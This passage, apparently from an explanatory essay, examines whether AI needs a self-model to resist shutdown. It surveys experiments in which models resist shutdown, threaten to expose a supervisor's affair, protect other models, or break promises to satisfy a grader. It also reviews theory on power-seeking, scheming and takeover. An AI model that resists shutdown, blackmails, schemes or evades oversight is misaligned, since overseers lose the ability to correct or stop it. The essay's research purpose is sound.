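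The last row is good evidence for the task-reward explanation, because the model accepted shutdown once it had nothing left to finish, even under the original, less explicit instructions. The threat to wipe and replace the model should have revealed a strong drive to survive if there was one, but a weak drive might have had no visible effect because the clear instructions had already brought acceptance to 100%. The same threat would have been a more sensitive test with the earlier prompt, where acceptance was 84%. Google DeepMind likewise doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

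Whenever Gemini failed to accept shutdown after the advance warning, its written reasoning included a statement that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. But in 89% of these failures, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle. Suspecting a test is a form of situational awareness, so self-knowledge did play a part in these runs, but it seems to have changed how the model interpreted the task rather than given it a reason to protect itself.

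### Is a reason to finish the task enough?

A commenter on the Google DeepMind report objected to blaming ambiguous instructions, arguing that the model recognises that staying on would help it reach its goal but gives more weight to an explicit order to stop. One of the researchers replied that a model may resist shutdown because it would prevent the model from completing its assigned task, or because the model acquired a general tendency to preserve itself during training. He considers the first explanation sufficient for the results. The commenter answered that the first is worrying enough, because shutdown interferes with almost any task, so a model with no lasting concern for itself could still work out again in every new session that staying on is useful.

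They disagree mainly about how dangerous the behaviour is. Both trace the model's reason for staying on to the task, which supports the task-reward explanation. Both also describe the model using a prediction about its own future, for example when it reasons "if this shuts down, the problems will stay unsolved", whereas the corridor agent makes no predictions.

That prediction might not require much of a self-model. The model could have learned only that a certain command ends the session, which would be equally true for a person at the same terminal. The same difficulty arose with the gridworld agent that predicts it will get stuck in a particular cell. The maths test can't show whether the model is predicting its own shutdown or just the end of the session, because the two always happen together.

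### How reward can spread a habit

Training can make a habit of getting past obstacles more common even if nobody rewards the habit itself. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at hard programming problems. In five it gives up at the first obstacle, and one of these succeeds. In the other five it pushes on, and four succeed. A success earns 1 and a failure 0. The covariance between reward and pushing on, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is

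(share that push on and succeed) − (share that succeed) × (share that push on) = 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

The covariance is positive, so rewarding success also tends to make pushing on more common. If both kinds of attempt succeeded equally often, it would be 0 and this effect would disappear.

The calculation is a simple use of the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, starting with a table-based policy trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and a second trait was only correlated with that quality. The second trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. When no available action showed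 the trait, training couldn't change how common it was.

This supports the task-reward explanation only as a possibility. A table has no self-model, so a trait can spread without one. The last result also limits the explanation, because the reward can't directly favour resisting shutdown if a language model never faces one during training. The resistance would have to carry over from something the model did practise, such as working around broken tools.

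Other recent work suggests that researchers may be able to check such explanations before training ends. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts the results of reinforcement learning from how common a behaviour is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The method could also predict whether a change in the reward would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a formal way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more common.

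Such methods could measure how often pushing past obstacles earns extra reward in a real training run. Those measurements alone would not support one explanation of shutdown avoidance over the other, because reward could also make a model more likely to use self-knowledge. The DReST experiments are more direct evidence that reward matters, because a different reward made language models less likely to influence their shutdown.

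### Learning what the grader wants

The first evidence linking training to shutdown avoidance in language models came from their answers to questions. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models expressed a greater desire to avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences between answers. Training changed what the models said about shutdown, but a model can produce such statements by imitating human writing, and people may have preferred answers in that style, so the result favours neither explanation.

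In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training, to test whether the model was increasingly guided by its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

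Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a programming task that it couldn't complete without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same trend appeared with harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. When the invented documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and did not mention the grader, the gap changed comparatively little during training.

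In both the promise test and the maths test, a model can finish its task only by disregarding something it has been told or has agreed to, but the promise test doesn't involve a shutdown. In some of the other tasks, the model had to decide whether to disable an oversight monitor, but the researchers measured only the style of its code.

The o3 results support part of each explanation. As expected under the task-reward explanation, reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to reward. But it responded to its belief about its grader, which involves situational awareness. Højmark and colleagues deliberately exclude agents that, like the corridor agent, earn high reward without representing the reward process. A model of the kind they studied might accept shutdown if it believed the grader rewarded compliance and resist if it believed the grader rewarded only finished work. Reward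 would explain how it came to behave this way, but we would need to know its beliefs about its training to predict its behaviour.

It is unclear how common this pattern is. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. One reason to expect this is that working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every task, while a narrower trick helps with only one kind of problem. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 experiment with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3's training also used rewards that a program can check, so this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a model that follows its grader.

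### Stopping recent models at work

The maths test used an artificial task and a surprise shutdown notice. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents doing programming work. It tested seven models on 150 tasks and sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

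Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. These rates are far below those in the maths test, but the requests were much plainer, so the difference doesn't show that newer models are less inclined to resist.

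In all three settings, models resisted least when the reason given for stopping was that their task had been cancelled. On SWE-chat, they failed to comply with 0.3% of cancellations, compared with 2.7% of simple requests to stop. This fits the task-reward explanation, since a model has nothing left to finish once its task is cancelled.

The self-knowledge explanation predicts more resistance to requests that mention ending the agent itself, but the results are mixed. On SWE-chat, a human overseer's order to terminate immediately met resistance in only 0.4% of tests, well below the rate for the simple request to stop. But on Terminal-Bench 2, the highest rate of resistance, 6.4%, was to a notice telling the model to terminate "this instance".

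The models' stated reasons also refer to unfinished work more often than to anything about the models themselves. The table shows the most relevant categories as shares of the noncompliant responses.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
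| None given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Between a quarter and a third of these responses gave one of the two task-related reasons. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and still postponed the shutdown because it hadn't submitted its finished work. Self-preservation has no category of its own, so any responses that gave it as a reason would be among the 8% to 17% labelled "other". These results modestly favour the task-reward explanation. However, Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish a model's motive, and more than half of the responses on SWE-bench Verified gave no reason.

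Some of what looks like resistance is suspicion that the request is fake, which supports neither explanation. In an earlier version of the experiment without signatures, Fable 5 failed to comply with 23.0% of requests on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 0.0% when it could check signatures. The same caution was useful when the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32 fakes, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had obeyed nearly all the genuine requests, stopped for 26.

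ShutdownMod can't rule out the self-knowledge explanation, because it tests only tasks given in the prompt. A model that had acquired a lasting goal during training might behave differently. The models also couldn't prevent a request from being sent, whereas the corridor agent does so by pressing its button.

### Avoidance without an unfinished task

The best evidence for the self-knowledge explanation comes from an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), described by Thorstad, in which Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In some versions, models made such threats when they faced replacement but had no goal that conflicted with the company's.

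Reward for finishing a task doesn't easily explain those versions. To respond as it did, the model also had to recognise itself as the system in the emails and predict what would happen to it, which takes more than knowing that a command ends a session. But the experiment doesn't show that the model valued its own survival. Many fictional characters use a secret to save themselves, and a model trained on such stories might continue the pattern once it had identified itself with the threatened character. The model would still need self-knowledge to do this, but not a drive produced by reinforcement learning.

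In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models also tried to prevent the shutdown of other models. Self-preservation doesn't explain this well, since the model's own operation wasn't at risk. Nor does task completion, since protecting another system isn't an obvious way to finish a task. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human concern for others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, the same reasons could contribute when a model resists its own shutdown.

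## Is a self-model a necessary premise in the argument that AI would resist shutdown?

A language model that recognises itself as the system a supervisor plans to shut down is clearly using knowledge about itself. The general argument that AI would resist shutdown may not depend on such knowledge, though. When people say that an AI needs a self-model before it will resist, they could mean any of four claims:

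- An AI needs a self-model to avoid shutdown at all.
- An AI needs a self-model to avoid shutdown as a reasoned means to a goal.
- An AI needs a self-model to avoid kinds of shutdown that it never met in training.
- An AI needs a self-model to hide such an aim from the people who train it.

Learned avoidance refutes the claim that an AI needs a self-model to avoid shutdown at all. The corridor agent uses a table of four numbers to learn to press its button, and Langlois and Everitt's Empirical Sarsa learned much the same behavior in an actual experiment. These agents provide little evidence for or against the other claims, because they don't reason about shutdown and have no aim to hide.

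### Who says that a self-model is needed?

The best-known arguments that AI would resist shutdown don't include a self-model among their premises. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) considers a machine whose goal is to play good chess. He concludes that if being turned off means playing no chess, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he also asks readers to take the chess robot's point of view and imagine being unplugged. Neither the word "yourself" nor the appeal to a point of view is a premise. Both help readers follow the argument, though they may suggest that the machine has a concept of itself.

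In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro limits his argument to "sufficiently powerful" AI systems and says it holds for almost all of them through learning and self-improvement. A system that improves itself probably has some representation of itself, but he doesn't make this a condition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) quotes the thesis and separates two claims within it. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as staying on, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

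Goal Realization, the claim that staying on would help a machine achieve its goals, doesn't require a self-model. Staying on would help a chess machine win more games whatever the machine represents. Goal Pursuit, the claim that the machine would pursue what helps it, depends on how the machine comes to choose its actions. A machine can come to pursue what would help it by reasoning with a self-model or by learning from repeated interruptions.

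Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, list avoiding shutdown among the ways a highly capable AI would probably pursue goals that conflict with human interests. They also say that a system with situational awareness, which includes knowledge of its supervisors and its training, could choose to misbehave only where it predicts that nobody will notice. They don't claim that a system needs this knowledge to avoid shutdown.

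Joe Carlsmith comes closest to making a self-model a requirement. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he names situational awareness as a prerequisite for scheming, which means performing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. His claim is about AIs that hide their aims, and he doesn't extend it to shutdown avoidance in general.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that some people who doubt AI would resist shutdown argue that an AI has no reason to resist unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. The corridor agent has neither a self-preservation instinct nor a self-model. The two are different, since an agent could represent itself accurately and be indifferent to its own survival.

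### Russell's coffee robot

The dispute about instinct became public in 2019, when Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the online discussion in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered them.

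Russell described a small Markov decision process in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best solution always includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to switch the robot off. He stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

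The calculation is short. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability p, the expected return is 1 − p without the button and 1 with it. Pressing is therefore better for any p above 0, provided it costs nothing. If pressing takes one extra step and the discount factor is 0.99, the comparison becomes

0.99 > 1 − p

so pressing is better only when p is above 1%. The corridor agent faces the same kind of comparison, with a threshold of 10%.

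Zador asked why anyone should think that switching off the human was the best solution, since people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that he had only described the best solution to the problem as he had defined it. Zador's point is still relevant to real robots, because the threat of retaliation makes pressing the button less worthwhile, which raises the threshold.

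LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that designers would have to be foolish to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. Russell countered that companies already choose the wrong objectives, citing LeCun's own remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. By the end, they mainly disagreed about how reliably people can choose and correct objectives. None of the arguments in the discussion depended on whether the robot had a self-model.

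LeCun later said that almost all AI systems are trained in advance and then carry out their tasks "with no regards to the objective", so they can't spontaneously depart from what they learned. That was a fair description of most systems in 2019, and it still describes the corridor agent once its training is over. But the agent keeps pressing the button, because it learned to do so during training.

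### Optimal policies for other rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) investigated whether results like Russell's depend on the particular reward. They compared the best policies for different reward functions in the same environment.

Suppose every state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, and shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. After shutdown, the agent collects that state's reward at every step, which is 0.5 on average. If it stays on and can choose between two states to remain in, it collects the better of two random rewards, which is 2/3 on average. With three states, the average is 3/4.

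Turner and colleagues define power in terms of this advantage:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the highest return available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The average is over the possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the choice between two states has a power of 2/3.

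The main theorems apply to any reward function, without assuming that rewards are random. They cover every way of reassigning the function's rewards to different states. For an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, most of these reassignments make it best to avoid shutdown, as long as the agent has at least two other states in which it could remain. Krakovna and Kramar later adapted the same reassignment of rewards to trained agents.

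In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost that catches the player sends the game to a single "game over" state. The player could reach thousands of other outcomes by moving away. Most reward functions therefore favour moving away, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

These results concern the best policies in environments with a finite number of states, all fully visible to the agent. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend further, but they leave the proof to future work. The theorems also don't describe how an agent would find the best policy. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the participants in the coffee debate should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be optimal, or how likely an agent is to learn to seek it.

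### An ideal agent that predicts its own death

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones that fit its observations, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. As in the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning, the agent is not part of its environment.

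AIXI can still predict its own death in a certain sense. For technical reasons, the probabilities that it gives to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing amount as the probability of death:

probability of death = 1 − (total probability of all next observations)

For example, an agent might expect to see a red light with probability 0.6 and a green light with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the chance that it observes nothing more and never acts again. This interpretation is still used, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes it in its account of earlier work on AIXI.

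Martin and colleagues prove that an agent with missing probability behaves exactly as it would if death were a state with a reward of 0 forever. Such an agent therefore avoids death if its other rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. It only has to compare 0 with the rewards it would otherwise get, which doesn't require it to represent a body or a power supply.

The proofs about seeking and avoiding death apply to a version of the agent that knows its environment from the start. AIXI has to learn its environment, and it gradually becomes certain that it will survive, even if the real danger never changes. Suppose it begins by giving equal weight to two environments, one with a 10% risk of death at every step and one that is safe but otherwise the same. Each step it survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 10 steps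 the ratio is 0.35, and after 50 it is 0.005.

Only the agent's own death would be evidence that its environment is dangerous, and the agent could never learn from that. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI becomes sure it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal, because it can remain wary of an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

### Whose reason is it?

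Someone who thinks reasoned avoidance requires a self-model could reply that the reasons in these examples belong to the researchers rather than the agents, just as the reason for a beam's thickness belongs to the engineer. Russell worked out why the coffee robot should press its button, and Turner and colleagues proved why most rewards favour staying on.

This is a good reply about the corridor agent. Interruptions explain why training raised the value of BUTTON, but the agent can't use that explanation as a reason, because its table holds only the resulting values. The reply also works against the theorems about optimal policies, since a policy can be a plain list of states and actions. The theorems show that staying on would be useful for many goals, which is Goal Realization, but they don't show that any agent reaches that conclusion by reasoning.

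The reply doesn't work against agents that plan. Suppose the coffee robot has a map of Russell's problem, with a 10% chance of interruption. It calculates that going straight for the coffee is worth 0.9 and that pressing the button first is worth 1, so it presses the button. Here the robot itself does the reasoning. Its map has to show that the "off" state has no reward and no way out, but it doesn't have to identify "off" as a condition of the robot. Martin and colleagues' agent, which knows its environment, plans in a similar way.

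One could call the robot's prediction a self-model, as with the agent that predicts it will get stuck in one cell. Reasoned avoidance would then require a self-model, but a route planner with dead ends on its map would nearly have one too. Under the stricter definition, an agent with a self-model must represent itself as an object, and reasoned avoidance doesn't require that. The stricter definition is more useful here because people who find resistance implausible tend to doubt that a machine could have a concept of itself, but are unlikely to doubt that it could represent a dead end.

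### Shutdowns unlike those in training

It is harder to say whether an agent needs a self-model to avoid unfamiliar kinds of shutdown. None of the works discussed here asserts that it does. A neural network without a self-model could avoid a new off-switch because the switch resembles one from training. The difficult cases are shutdowns unlike anything the agent has encountered.

For example, a language model whose only experience of being stopped is having its sessions interrupted might read a memo announcing that its company will retire a certain model on Friday. It would have to know that it is that model to see that the memo matters. This seems to require what Ngo and colleagues call situational awareness, which they define as skill at identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the system itself and its circumstances, and then using it.

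As AIXI survives, its estimate of its own risk eventually falls to zero, whatever the true risk is. This is another reason to think that a self-model would help. A soldier who has crossed a minefield 50 times still has good reason to fear the next crossing, because he knows that mines have killed other people and that his body is like theirs.

An agent might also avoid an unfamiliar shutdown without knowing that it is the one being shut down. Suppose an AI agent is preparing a report and finds a notice that process 4312 will stop at 5 p.m. The agent learns from the computer's records that the report depends on this process, so it reschedules the stop. The agent is process 4312, but it doesn't need to know this. A human colleague who wanted the report finished could reason the same way.

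*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 critique of research on AI scheming, distinguishes a model that has general knowledge of how people test language models from one that can use this knowledge to change its behaviour when it is being tested itself. The agent with the report has only the general kind of knowledge about process 4312. It represents the process that will be shut down, and that process is the agent itself, so some people would call this representation a self-model and others wouldn't.

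Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about new situations doesn't settle whether the argument needs a self-model. The theorem doesn't mention one, but it assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal even in states it has never visited. To do so reliably, the agent would have to know that it can't leave the new shutdown state. The theorem assumes the agent has this knowledge, and whether it could get it without a self-model is an open question. The answer probably depends on how closely the new shutdown resembles familiar obstacles to the task.

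### Hiding the aim from trainers

Some forms of concealment don't need a self-model. The gridworld agents that took a short cut only when their supervisor was absent relied on a single element of their input. If trainers penalised the corridor agent whenever they saw it press the button, it could similarly learn to press it only when nobody was watching.

Ngo and colleagues describe two other cases of behaviour that misled evaluators. In a 2001 experiment, digital organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour while researchers were evaluating them and resume it afterwards. In another experiment, people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. In each case, the behaviour that misled the evaluators survived or earned reward. Ngo and colleagues point out that penalties can have the same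 effect, because they remove the misbehaviour that supervisors catch and leave subtler kinds in place.

Scheming is more demanding, because the model has to behave well during training to gain something later. Trial and error can't teach this directly if the gain comes after training ends. In Carlsmith's example, training runs from January to July, so no update to the model can depend on what its actions lead to after July.

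Even a delay within training can remove the incentive. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. When researchers ran a test of this kind, simple policy-gradient agents that treated each day as a separate episode learned to take the 1 point.

A model that schemes must therefore get the strategy from somewhere else, most plausibly a prediction about how training works and when it will end. In one experiment described in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a language model wrote that it had "little choice" if it wanted to avoid having its values modified. That reasoning refers to the model's own future training. *Lessons from a Chimp* questions whether such experiments show that scheming is emerging in leading systems, but the experiments illustrate the kind of knowledge a scheming model would use.

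It is less clear how detailed this knowledge has to be. Carlsmith distinguishes general information about the world from self-locating information, such as which model the system is and which laboratory is training it. He notes that a model could start scheming with very little self-locating information. It might reason that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will probably achieve more of its goals if it performs well now and waits for more power. Such a model would still need to know that it is something training can change. Scheming plausibly requires at least this much self-knowledge, and no example here contradicts that.

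The requirement may not provide much protection, because many useful systems will have this knowledge anyway. Carlsmith imagines a robot butler that has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, and what its abilities are to judge which tasks to accept. He thinks coding assistants may need less of this knowledge, and developers should explore keeping it out of systems where possible.

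Early language models already had some self-knowledge. Ngo and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 correctly answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its architecture and training. Carlsmith warns that a model may have memorised such answers without connecting them to its own situation, but he thinks people are often too quick to dismiss a model's apparent understanding.

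### Does avoiding shutdown lead to taking control?

The argument about shutdown is usually part of a larger argument that AI could permanently take power from humanity. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown doesn't by itself lead to this. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI might find it useful to stay on but be unwilling to disempower humanity to do so.

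He also thinks the theorems about shutdown address a different stage of the argument. They help answer the objection that people could switch off an AI that was trying to take control, but they don't show that an AI would try to take control. Turner and colleagues suggest that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they call this a conjecture. They also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power away from others.

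Thorstad's other objections concern the method of counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent can move around but never leave. Suppose an agent can remain in any of three ordinary states or any of nine Dreamland states. Across all the ways of assigning twelve different rewards to these states, the highest reward falls in Dreamland three quarters of the time. The method therefore predicts that most agents will choose Dreamland, although entering it amounts to shutting down.

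One could respond that a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states alike. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this gives up the assumption behind the count, that every reassignment of rewards is equally relevant. As with the albino snake, he argues that counting the values an agent could have is a poor guide to the values it is likely to have.

These are strong objections to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting rewards. They are weaker against learned avoidance, which doesn't rely on a count. If the corridor agent's supervisor sent it to Dreamland instead of switching it off, and every state there gave a reward of 0, the agent would still learn to press the button.

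The corridor agent also supports Thorstad's main point, because it disables its switch in every episode without acquiring anything else. Russell's robot does harm a human to stay on, but only because the problem includes no other way to prevent the interruption. The argument from shutdown avoidance to the loss of human control needs further assumptions about the agent's goals, abilities and other options. One of these might well be that the agent has a self-model, since keeping people from regaining control would require predicting how they would respond to it.

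### What we can infer from a missing self-model, or from resistance

An agent with no concept of itself can learn to avoid shutdown from reward alone, and can even plan to avoid it using a map that marks shutdown as a dead end. A developer therefore can't conclude that a warehouse robot will accept shutdown just because it lacks a self-model. The developer would learn more by checking whether interruptions reduced the robot's reward during training, and whether any of its actions could make interruptions less likely.

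Knowing more can even make an agent more willing to accept shutdown. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that is unsure whether its plan would be good for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of

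0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and stops only the harmful action, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore leaves its off-switch working. If it instead treats the person as part of the environment, like a fault that stops it at random 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the robot acts without permission.

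The robot defers because it represents that it could be wrong and treats the person's decision as evidence of whether it is. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad similarly argues that a request to shut down should make an AI more concerned that continuing would have terrible results. The corridor agent can't defer on these grounds, because its table can't represent that a supervisor may know better. Deferring isn't always right, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off-switch. Carey's agent, which avoids its button for a small gain, also shows that this kind of deference can fail.

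We also can't safely infer that a system has a self-model from its resistance to shutdown. Resistance is evidence of a self-model only if it is more likely in systems that have one. Suppose that all the systems under study were trained with frequent interruptions they could easily prevent, and that 20% of these systems have a self-model. If 90% of the systems with a self-model resist, and so do 90% of those without one, then seeing a system resist leaves the probability that it has a self-model at 20%.

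Now suppose that nobody interrupted the systems in training, and that each learns of its shutdown for the first time from a memo. If 60% of those with a self-model resist, and only 5% of those without one, a system that resists has a self-model with probability

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show why an observer needs to know a system's training history before treating resistance as a sign of self-knowledge.
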